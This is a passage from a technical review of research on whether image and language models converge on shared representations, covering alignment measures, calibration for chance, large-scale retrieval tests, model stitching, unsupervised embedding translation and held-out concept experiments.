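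The argument from human practice is strongest for photographs and captions, since people choose what to photograph and what to write. If people mostly photograph and write about cows in fields, an image model and a language model can both associate cows with grass without either having learned what cows need. The argument is weaker for a camera and a finger on the same robot, because the edges of a cube cause both signals regardless of anyone's habits. Even then, the kernel reflects only what tended to occur together while the robot was collecting data. If every cube in the workshop were red and heavy, systems using a camera and a weighing scale would agree closely about the cubes, but both could be wrong about a cube that someone had painted blue and hollowed out.

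## Image models and language models compared on captioned pictures

Most of the evidence on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from captioned pictures, because the web holds millions of them and good models exist for both images and text. Huh and colleagues published the original experiment in 2024. Gröger and colleagues have since repeated it with a correction for chance agreement, and Koepke and colleagues have repeated it with up to 15 million pictures. The two groups disagree about what the remaining agreement consists of.

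### The 2024 experiments

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They ran the pictures through image networks of several sizes. Some had learned to classify labelled photographs, some, such as DINOv2, had learned from pictures alone, and some were CLIP models, whose training had involved text. They ran the captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and nobody knew in advance which layers would match, so they computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with $k = 10$, for every pairing of an image layer with a text layer and kept the highest score.

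The alignment score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted web text. Better image models also scored higher, and CLIP models scored highest, though they lost some of their lead after further training on image classification. The score reached only about 0.16 out of 1, against a chance level of 0.01. So for a typical picture, one or two of its ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

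"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" found that longer captions raise the alignment between image models and language models. It tested this by having a language model shorten very detailed picture descriptions to several lengths. Language models that aligned better with the image model DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

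The results depended on the choice of measure and vector. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. When they restricted CKA to each item's nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as they included fewer neighbours. They averaged each language model's vectors over all the words of a caption because the last word's vector alone gave no strong signal.

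In the companion experiment, which used the same score on 1,000 photographs, the more capable of 78 vision models also agreed more with one another. A model counted as solving a benchmark task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. The result is good evidence that competent image models are alike, but weaker evidence that they keep converging. Sixty of the 78 were fairly small networks with contrastive training that differed largely in their training images, some of which were synthetic, and another was an untrained network with random weights. Some of the variety among the weak models probably came from these unusual training sets.

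### Agreement by chance in wide and deep models

Larger language models tend to be better, but they also have longer vectors and more layers. Gröger and colleagues show that both can raise the alignment score between two unrelated representations.

The width problem affects CKA and similar measures. The numerator of linear CKA sums a squared dot product for every pair of coordinates, one from each model. Over 1,024 pictures, two unrelated coordinates rarely have a dot product of exactly zero, and because squares can't be negative, these chance amounts add up. If the vectors of both models are pure noise with $d$ independent coordinates, linear CKA on $n$ items is about $d/(n+d)$. For 1,024 items, that is 0.2 when $d = 256$ and 0.8 when $d = 4{,}096$. Coordinates in real models are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with width. The neighbour score avoids this problem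 because its chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$.

Depth inflates any score that is the maximum over pairs of layers. An image model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 have 288 such pairs, and two models twice as deep have 1,152. The highest of 1,152 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 288.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and take the maximum again. After many shuffles (200 in their simulations), they set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The calibrated score is

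$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score remains 1. Shuffling breaks only the link between picture and caption and doesn't change the width or depth of either model, so it measures the part of the score that width and depth alone produce.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of vectors can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the image models more closely on which pictures were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.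 The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, under which representations converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods.

This result concerns whether similarity rises with capability and is little evidence of how high the similarity is. Calibrated CKA could be high for every model without rising with capability. Koepke and colleagues applied the same correction to the same 1,024 pictures with new, longer captions, and a nonlinear version of CKA was still between 0.66 and 0.82. A correlation of 0.45 is also above zero. The calibration removes most of the evidence that global similarity grows as language models improve, but image and language models may still share a good deal of global structure.

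### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as queries but drew their neighbours from much larger collections, after removing duplicate images and captions. For DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, the neighbour score at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million pictures. At $k = 1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

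The score expected by chance also falls, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what unrelated models would score. Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at about 800, which fits a collection of one million. They argue that an overlap of about 1% can't count as convergence, however far it exceeds chance, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

With a fixed $k$, the test gets much harder as the collection grows. Suppose 1,100 pictures fall into 100 categories of 11, and two models agree perfectly about the categories but order the pictures within each category at random. With $k = 10$, every picture's neighbours are the ten other members of its category, and the score is 1. If the collection grows to 1.1 million pictures, with 11,000 per category, each model picks ten of 10,999 candidates at random, and the score falls to 0.0009 even though neither model has changed.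 If $k$ instead grows to 1% of the collection's size, the score stays close to 1.

The real models behaved similarly. With $k$ set to 1% of the collection, the score was stable from a thousand pictures to 15 million. In the original set, 1% is ten pictures, so the stable score is roughly the original 0.135, and even the coarse agreement is far from complete.

To test whether any two models would show the same fall at fixed $k$, Koepke and colleagues repeated the enlargement with pairs of models of the same modality. At $k = 1$, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 throughout, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. Models from the same family share a training recipe, which makes agreement easier. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder do not share one, and they agreed less, but their agreement still fell much less than agreement between image and language models. Same-modality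 scores fell by a factor of two at most, compared with about fifty for the image-text pair. The image and language models therefore do order similar pictures differently, and the stricter test alone does not explain the fall in their score.

Other explanations did not account for the drop either. It remained with new layers chosen for each collection size, with larger models or models from other families, and with descriptions averaging 478 words in place of the captions of a million pictures. The longer descriptions did raise the scores at every size.

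In testing the Aristotelian hypothesis, Gröger and colleagues treat the ten nearest of 1,024 pictures as a local neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues object that this is coarse, because the same fraction of a million pictures would be about 10,000. In DINOv2, the mean cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour was 0.80 in the small set and 0.91 in the set of a million (1 would mean the same direction). For captions in OpenLLaMA, the figures were 0.50 and 0.76. On this view, the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that seems to vanish both measure the same broad overlap.

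Koepke and colleagues seem to be right about what $k = 10$ measures in a set of 1,024, but their results also confirm part of what Gröger and colleagues found. Among a million pictures, stronger language models still agree more with DINOv2 about which 1% of the pictures are closest. The trend disappears only at $k = 10$, where all the scores are so low that differences between models would be hard to see. The experiments do not support the stronger reading of "local", in which the two kinds of model increasingly pick out the same few truly similar pictures.

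Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the 2024 paper that proposed the hypothesis, discussed these disagreements with Koepke and colleagues, who thank him in their acknowledgments. The 2024 paper predicted that alignment would keep rising as models improve. It did not predict a complete match between photographs and captions, because it acknowledged that models with access to different information cannot reach identical representations.

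### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues tested that prediction with 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer ones. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a line relating benchmark performance to alignment with DINOv2 in the 19 older models, then checked how well the line predicted alignment in the newer ones. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative $R^2$ means that the line does worse than guessing the newer models' average alignment every time.

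| Benchmark | Neighbour score, 19 older models | Neighbour score, newer models | RSA, newer models | CKA, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
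| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

The neighbour score's trend partly continues on the two benchmarks closest to what language models are trained to do. On the four tests of knowledge and reasoning, newer language models are more capable than older ones but no better aligned with DINOv2. This plateau appears for all four sizes of DINOv2, both in language models trained only to predict text and in those further trained as assistants.

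A straight line fitted some of these relationships poorly, particularly on GSM8K, where Huh and colleagues had described a sudden rise. Koepke and colleagues also fitted flexible curves to the RSA and CKA scores, and those curves flattened too, so the plateau does not depend on fitting a straight line.

Its cause is less clear. The test kept the image side fixed and used the original Wikipedia captions, many of which are short. Koepke and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that such captions limit the measurable alignment, and the same limit could be holding down the newest models' scores here. All 55 models have downloadable weights, since the test requires their internal vectors, and none is newer than 2025. The test did not include the largest systems of 2026 or examine what happens when image and language models improve together.

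### Several captions for one picture

Koepke and colleagues also dropped the one-to-one pairing of pictures and captions, using a data set with 11 generated captions for each real picture and 12 generated pictures for each text prompt. They adapted the neighbour score so that any caption of the right picture counted as a match. At $k = 10$, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures per prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions per picture. It declined similarly on real Wikipedia pictures with several captions.

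On the same vectors, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as pictures were added and between 0.47 and 0.50 as captions were added. RSA was just as steady. The drop in nearest-neighbour overlap therefore comes from the measure itself. With 12 pictures of one prompt in the set, a picture's nearest neighbours are mostly the other 11, but the prompt's nearest neighbours have to be different prompts. The two lists would hardly overlap even if the models arranged the prompts identically.

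*Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) used a different measure and found that alignment rose when pictures had several captions. The study compared DINOv2 models with BLOOM and OpenLLaMA models on 1,000 items. It fitted a linear regression to predict one model's vectors from the other's, and used the correlation between predicted and actual vectors as the alignment score. When the vectors of several captions for the same picture were averaged, alignment rose with each caption added. The same happened when several generated pictures of one caption were averaged. Averaging reduces the influence of whatever each writer happened to mention. This doesn't contradict the falling neighbour score, because He and colleagues merged the extra captions into one item, whereas Koepke and colleagues added them as separate items, which increased the number of possible neighbours.

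He and colleagues also used pairs of generated pictures in which people had chosen the better match to a prompt. Across all model pairs combined, the preferred pictures aligned more strongly with the prompt. They interpreted this as agreement on fine distinctions, but it could equally mean that the rejected pictures left out part of what the prompt described and so shared less information with it. Their corresponding result for captions is weaker evidence still, because they used CLIP scores in place of human preferences, and CLIP is trained to match pictures with text.

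### Broad categories and fine order

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes such as dog breeds and kitchen tools, to find out where image and language models agree. Google's Gemini wrote captions of several lengths for each photograph, from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. The researchers compared 12 language models, which were given the captions, with the image model DINOv2, and used the agreement between good image models as a ceiling.

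| Measure | Image-text agreement as a share of the image-image ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA between class averages | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the weakest image pair) |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |
| RSA over all pairs of photographs | 51–58% |

CKA and RSA differ so much because CKA gives most weight to the largest directions of variation. Koepke and colleagues reduced both representations to their few largest directions and then restored the others one at a time. With only the three largest directions, which accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. As they restored the rest, RSA fell to 0.55, while CKA changed by only 0.01. RSA fell by only 0.02 between two image models and by 0.003 between two language models. The smaller directions therefore hold real structure that models of the same modality share but models of different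 modalities do not.

They conclude that images and text share coarse structure but organise fine structure differently. Most of their evidence supports this, but the within-class figure fits less well. Relative to the ceiling, image and language models agree about as well on the order of photographs within a class as on the arrangement of the classes, and much better than they do on the whole set of distances. In a balanced sample of 1,000 classes, more than 99% of pairs contain photographs from different classes, so the low overall RSA mainly reflects distances such as that between a particular spaniel and a particular teapot. Averaging each class into one point raises the agreement to 0.79, which suggests that the peculiarities of individual photographs affect these long distances differently in the two kinds of model. Huh and colleagues hold that exact similarities between unrelated things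 matter little, and anyone who shares that view will worry less about the 51–58% than about the collapse of nearest-neighbour agreement in large collections.

Longer captions increased agreement between image models and language models only up to a point. On ImageNet, agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, longer Gemini captions raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64, with little improvement beyond 250 words. Agreement between language models given the same captions was 0.92 or more. The original Wikipedia captions produced lower agreement than any of the Gemini captions, and agreement between language models from different families fell as low as 0.75.

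Koepke and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to organisation rather than missing information, because the gap did not keep closing as the captions became more complete. They suggest that both kinds of model represent the details but give them different importance. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot fully rule out missing information. A visual detail that Gemini fails to notice is absent from its captions at every length. Each caption is also compared as a single vector, an average over all its words, and averaging 500 words may blur details in every language model in the same way. Two language models would then still agree closely with each other despite the blurring.

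### Video and sound

The same pattern appears with video and sound, though the evidence is thinner. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test of enlarging the collection, using up to 100,000 captioned videos and 100,000 captioned sound recordings. As both collections grew, the neighbour score fell when $k$ was small and fixed, but stayed stable when $k$ was 1% of the collection. Stronger language models aligned slightly better with the video model, but no better with the audio model. Koepke and colleagues suspect that the audio captions were too short to allow an improvement.

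Gröger and colleagues compared four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, with their language models. Calibrated CKA again showed no trend. The neighbour score rose with the quality of the language model, but only for the two largest video models. A weak video model appears to limit alignment no matter how good the language model is.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

The contrast between local and global similarity has another weakness. The neighbour score depends only on which items are close, while CKA and Procrustes distance depend on numerical similarities. When Gröger and colleagues moved from one kind of measure to the other, they changed both the scale of the comparison and what they were comparing. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tries to separate these two changes.

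The comparison used a global measure that ignores distances, built from minimum spanning trees. If each item were a pin on a board, the tree would be the network that connects all the pins with the least total length of string. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. When the captions are shuffled, two trees share only about two links on average.

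With the same kind of calibration, the same 204 model pairs all agreed more than chance on both neighbours and tree links. Both scores generally rose with model size, and their rank correlation across the pairs was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence in which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then required the distances to match too. For a link between items $i$ and $j$ that both models have, they multiplied its contribution by

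$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_A(i,j)-\log D_B(i,j)|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the distances in the two models, put on a common scale. (This $\tau$ sets how strict the comparison is and has nothing to do with the calibration threshold.) A pair of distances that differ by 10% counts for 0.91 of a match at $\tau = 1$, for 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$, and for almost nothing at $\tau = 0.01$.

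| Strictness | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline was inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower the weight of an imperfect match. For both scores, tightening the rule also weakened the rise in alignment with model size, which is more informative than the decline itself. The same pattern appeared with a different definition of distance and in a comparison of 143 pairs of video and language models. As models get larger, their agreement about which items belong together therefore increases much more clearly than their agreement about the distances between those items.

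The evidence for global agreement is weaker than the measure's name implies. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. Among 1,024 items there are at least 512 such links, so they make up at least half of each tree, and the high correlation between the two scores partly results from how they are defined. A tree also needs only one link to connect a tight cluster of animals to the rest of the pictures, so it contains little information about how the clusters are positioned relative to one another. You and colleagues used the original 1,024 pictures, so the objection that this set is too sparse to test fine structure also applies to their results.

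### Shared attributes with different weights

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why models could agree on neighbours but not on distances. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model's vector for an object is roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes. The Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, would combine a direction for tourist attractions with one for transport infrastructure. They write the representation of an item $X$ as

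$$f(X)=A\,(Z\odot M)+\eta.$$

$Z$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the item has. It is the same for every model, but the other parts can vary. $M$ gives each attribute a weight ($\odot$ multiplies entries one by one), $A$ assigns each attribute a direction, and $\eta$ is error from limited training data.

If each item has few attributes, the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the error is small, then the similarity of two items is close to a sum over the attributes they share:

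$$\langle f(X_1),f(X_2)\rangle\;\approx\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared}}M_i(X_1)\,M_i(X_2).$$

Under these assumptions, Bangachev and colleagues prove that items sharing enough attributes are close in every model, and that close items must share some attributes. The similarities still depend on the weights, which come from each model's training.

A photograph of a yellow car at night shares two attributes with one of a yellow car by day, two with one of a red car at night, and none with one of a sleeping dog. Any model of this kind places both cars nearer to the original photograph than the dog. Which car is nearer depends on whether the model gives more weight to colour or to time of day. In a small collection, the choice is usually between something like a car and a dog, so the models agree. In a collection of millions, the ten nearest neighbours all share most of the original's attributes,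 so their order depends on the weights. This account was designed to explain the earlier results, but it also fits those of Koepke and colleagues.

The evidence that attributes are the shared part is so far indirect. Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The rewritten vectors were often more alike across images and text than the originals, as one would expect if attributes are shared. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the results to equal length also consistently increased alignment, which suggests that some of the disagreement is a fixed offset in each model.

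They also predicted that models should agree most about things they have seen often, because more data means less error. They tested this on common English words, comparing language models with models built to produce text embeddings. Agreement was higher for more frequent words, and the shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as it would be with sampling error. This supports the account of error in $\eta$, but both kinds of model learn from text, so it doesn't show that the same rule holds between pictures and captions.

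## Joining separately trained models of images and text

Stitching two models together can show whether one can use the other's vectors, which an alignment score can't show. Researchers who stitch an image model to a language model can give the combination a task that neither could do alone, such as describing a photograph in words.

### A linear map into a frozen language model

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues connected image encoders to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. For each encoder, they trained a single linear layer connecting it to GPT-J and left both models unchanged. GPT-J turns each piece of its input text into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The linear layer turned the encoder's output for a photograph into a sequence of vectors of that size. GPT-J received these vectors in place of words and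 generated a caption. The researchers trained the layer on Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3 million captioned web images.

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) described an earlier system, Frozen, which also mapped image features linearly into an unchanged language model but trained the image encoder on captions at the same time. Merullo and colleagues found that tuning the encoder in this way brought little benefit and often made results worse. FROMAGe, from *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023), kept both models frozen and added linear layers to map between them in both directions.

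Merullo and colleagues compared three image encoders trained with different amounts of language. BEIT learned only from images, by predicting hidden parts of them. An NF-ResNet learned to sort photographs into named categories, and CLIP learned to match images with full captions. All three conveyed visual properties, such as an animal's size, to GPT-J equally well. CLIP and the NF-ResNet were better at conveying exact categories, such as hippo or elephant. With BEIT, GPT-J often named something related but wrong.

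The comparison did not control for the number of vectors supplied per image, which was two for the NF-ResNet, 144 for CLIP and 196 for BEIT. GPT-J could also guess objects from the words it had already written. After "the beach", it might add a sandcastle because beaches and sandcastles often appear together in text, whether or not the image vectors encoded one. Merullo and colleagues think this guessing affected few of their results.

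Many current vision-language models use a similar connection. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how an adapter, either linear or a small nonlinear network, turns image vectors into inputs for a language model. In LLaVA, a well-known open model, the image encoder usually comes from CLIP, and a second stage of training also changes the language model. Because these parts have been trained to connect images with text, LLaVA's good performance is weaker evidence about separately trained models than the BEIT result.

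### What the trained map can contribute

A connection can work even when the two models represent completely different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise greyscale handwritten digits and another to name the colour of plain patches. They stitched the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers and trained the connecting map on colour patches, assigning each of ten colours to one of the digit network's ten outputs. The combined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every depth where they joined the networks. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task.

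They then removed the first network. They picked ten random vectors, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and treated each cluster of copies as a class. A small map was again enough for the digit network to classify the noise. A network trained on ImageNet photographs classified clustered noise with 100% accuracy when the noise entered at a late layer, compared with 76% on ImageNet photographs. In another test, they fed features from an image classifier into the last layer of a birdsong recogniser, which then classified photographs from ten classes with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% on birdsong.

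Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to clustering. The sender's vectors fall into well-separated groups, and a map can send each group to a region the receiver already assigns to a label. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around the ten centres. But some pairs could not be joined. The features of a network trained on images with misleading textures reached at most 49% accuracy in the ordinary ImageNet network, possibly because they were already poorly separated.

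Captioning is a harder test, because the same map has to work for new photographs and new combinations of objects. But BEIT's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, so a linear map can send up to 1,024 linearly independent concept vectors to any destinations. If the training captions cover zebras, pizzas and umbrellas, training can fit the map to send each concept to the right place in the language model, even if the two models arrange them differently. Merullo and colleagues' results therefore don't show how similar the two models' arrangements already were.

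Researchers have proposed ways to separate the two contributions. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights to measure how much the map learns. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* trains the combined network to reproduce the receiver's internal processing as well as its final answer, which makes the map less able to learn arbitrary assignments. Researchers can also withhold the pairs from which the map would learn those assignments.

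### Translation without paired examples

Matching two models' vectors without known pairs relies on irregularity in the distances between the vectors, and it can fail when those distances are too regular. The same is true of matching the towns on two unlabelled maps of the same five towns, one of them rotated. If the distances between the towns are irregular enough, only one matching preserves them. If the towns form a regular pentagon, ten matchings do, and there is no way to choose between them.

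Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, applied this idea to text encoders, which turn a passage of text into one vector. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from encoder 1 and a million from encoder 2, computed from different passages. An input adapter $A_1$ or $A_2$ first sends each vector into a common space, where a shared network $T$ processes it. An output adapter $B_1$ or $B_2$ then produces a vector in one of the original spaces. The translation from encoder 1 to encoder 2, and the reconstruction of a vector in its own space, are

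$$F_1=B_2\circ T\circ A_1,\qquad R_1=B_1\circ T\circ A_1.$$

The parts are nonlinear networks that train together under four requirements:

- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real vectors of the target encoder. A second network tries to tell them apart, and vec2vec learns to fool it. The same contest takes place in the common space.
- A vector that passes through the common space and back into its own space should be unchanged.
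- A vector translated to the other encoder and back should also be unchanged.
- The similarities among translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

Vec2vec could fool the second network with realistic vectors and still assign them to the wrong passages. The other requirements rule out many wrong assignments. To check for any that remained, Jha and colleagues translated a vector and compared it with the target encoder's vectors for thousands of passages, to see whether the closest one belonged to the same passage. The table covers encoders built on different pretrained networks. When encoders were built on the same network, their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation, so success on those pairs is little evidence that vec2vec works.

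| Test material | Candidates | Correct passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-based text, like the training data | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia-based text, with CLIP as one of the encoders | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The Wikipedia result is striking because random matching would be right only about 0.01% of the time, and vec2vec was trained without any examples of matching vectors. The translated vectors also kept some of the text's content. For some pairs of encoders, Jha and colleagues could use those vectors alone to extract information about up to 80% of a set of emails.

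The main tests of vec2vec, however, do not involve different observation channels. The vec2vec paper proposes a "strong" Platonic Representation Hypothesis only for models with the same objective and modality. In the CLIP comparison, both encoders received text, so it tested whether vec2vec can translate to and from a text encoder trained with images. It failed for some encoders. Between CLIP and the encoder GTE, for example, vec2vec almost never ranked the right passage first in either direction.

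The method is also delicate. For one pair of encoders, removing any one of several components reduced the share of correct first choices from 91% to zero. With 10,000 vectors from one encoder instead of a million, the share was 1%, but with 50,000 it was 81%. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. A successor, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations.

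### Blind matching of images and words

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did try to match images with text. They averaged an image model's vectors over all photographs of a class, such as cats, and a language model's vectors over several phrases naming the class. This gave one image vector and one text vector per class. They then hid which belonged together and looked for the assignment $\pi$ under which the two sets of pairwise similarities, $X$ and $Y$, agreed best:

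$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j} l\big(X_{ij},\,Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big).$$

Here $l$ measures the disagreement between two similarities. If cats are close to dogs and far from aeroplanes in both models, an assignment that swaps dogs and aeroplanes produces large disagreements.

With ten classes there are about 3.6 million assignments, and a computer can find the best one with certainty. Most pairs of models did better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The image model DINOv2 did best on average. It reached 80% with one language model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 100% with another on a similar set.

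Schnaus and colleagues then built an image classifier without using any image-text pairs. They used an algorithm to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters by their image vectors, then matched the clusters to the ten class names. The best version labelled 51% of the photographs correctly, which is weak for a classifier but above the 10% expected by chance.

Larger problems are much harder to solve, since 40 classes have about $8\times10^{47}$ possible assignments. Schnaus and colleagues' solver could prove that it had found the best assignment for up to 40 classes, while a leading commercial solver produced no answer beyond 40 within an hour and a half. Accuracy was often high below 40 classes and fell above that. The matching didn't use the correct pairing, but Schnaus and colleagues had used it to select classes, from sets of 100, that were arranged similarly in the two models.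 The larger tests therefore show that some groups of up to a few dozen classes have matching arrangements, but they don't show that an arbitrary group could be matched.

Averaging each class into one vector also makes the problem easier by removing the peculiarities of individual photographs. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and don't scale to real collections of images and text. As supporting evidence, Schnaus and colleagues observed that shuffling the correct pairs steadily lowered the alignment score, but the same happened with networks that had random weights, so this doesn't show that training produced the shared arrangement.

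### Models trained on both modalities

CLIP's two encoders learn to match photographs with captions, but the image vectors and the text vectors occupy separate regions, a phenomenon known as the modality gap. The photograph of a red mug and the words "a red mug" therefore end up at points some distance apart.

An invented example shows how CLIP's training can tolerate such a gap. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with matching captions and 0.1 with mismatched ones. Now add a coordinate that is 1 for every photograph and −1 for every caption. The similarity of matching pairs falls to (0.9 − 1)/2 = −0.05, and that of mismatched pairs to (0.1 − 1)/2 = −0.45. Each photograph is still most similar to its own caption, and CLIP's learned scaling factor can make up for the smaller difference. But two unrelated captions that had a similarity of 0.1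 now have 0.55, so they are much closer to each other than to the photographs they describe.

This kind of gap does not damage shared structure, because subtracting the average image vector and the average text vector removes it. Researchers disagree about what causes the gap in CLIP. Gideoni and colleagues report that Liang and colleagues (2022) attributed it to how the two encoders are initialized and to the training process, while Schrodi and colleagues (2025) attributed it to the different amounts of information in images and captions. A change in training could close the gap if the first explanation is right, but the second implies that closing it would require more informative captions.

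Individual features can respond to both images and text despite the gap. In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported a unit in CLIP's image encoder that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". CLIP received the word as pixels, so all of these were image inputs. Stronger evidence came from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the internal vectors of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that accepts text and images, into millions of features. They used only text to find the features, so their search method can't explain why one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to photographs of it. Such examples show that a jointly trained model can use one feature for a concept in both modalities. They don't show what proportion of its features work this way, and they aren't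 direct evidence about whether separately trained models converge.

### Concepts missing from the paired data

If two models arrange concepts similarly, a map learned from some concepts should work for others. Gideoni and colleagues cite a precedent. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that a linear map from English to Spanish word vectors could translate words outside its training pairs, which a map that had only memorised those pairs could not have done.

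Gideoni and colleagues ran the equivalent test with images and text. They removed several concepts, including zebras, pizzas and umbrellas, from the paired data used to connect an image encoder to a language model. The encoder could already classify zebras, and the language model could already answer questions about them, but no example in the paired data linked an image of a zebra to text. They tested small systems, in which they trained an adapter between a frozen image classifier and a frozen GPT-2, and a large one, a version of LLaVA they trained with an image encoder that had learned from labelled images rather than captions. The tests used about 100 photographs of each concept.

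| System | Concepts left out | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a matching text, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Writing a caption, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

More powerful adapters did not solve the problem. Two kinds of nonlinear adapter raised the small captioning system's score only to 2.0% and 2.2%.

The larger model's 21.5% may overstate how well it generalised. Gideoni and colleagues filtered images and captions to remove the chosen concepts, but at first they missed about 20 examples spelled "tooth brush". These were enough for LLaVA to detect toothbrushes much more often. With a stricter image filter, scores generally fell by about half. But LLaVA doesn't seem to have been guessing from context, because it still scored 19.6% when asked only to name the main object.

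LLaVA described one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe" and said a boy standing in the rain with an umbrella was holding a kite. The stripes and the general kind of animal reached the language model, but the exact category didn't. Merullo and colleagues saw much the same with BEIT.

The successful linear maps are compatible with this failure because the tasks have different requirements. A partly memorised map can caption new photographs of familiar concepts if the image vectors contain the relevant information and the map has learned where each concept belongs. That isn't enough to recognise a held-out concept such as zebras, because the map has learned only from horses, giraffes and other things. It will put zebras in the right place only if the relations among concepts are similar enough in the two models.

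The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the difference between images and text. All the image encoders in the held-out tests were trained as classifiers, which rewards separating zebras from horses but gives little reason to record how the two are alike. A self-supervised encoder such as DINOv2 might do better. The experiment also didn't test a map between two image models. Such a map, trained without zebras, might misplace them too, so the change of modality may not explain the whole drop.

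### Whether a linear map can exist

Gideoni and colleagues also make a more general claim, that no linear map between existing image and language representations can preserve concepts. They start from a theorem. Let $v_i$ be one model's vector for concept $i$ and $w_i$ the other's. A linear map that sends every $v_i$ to $w_i$ exists if and only if, for all numbers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_i a_i w_i=0.$$

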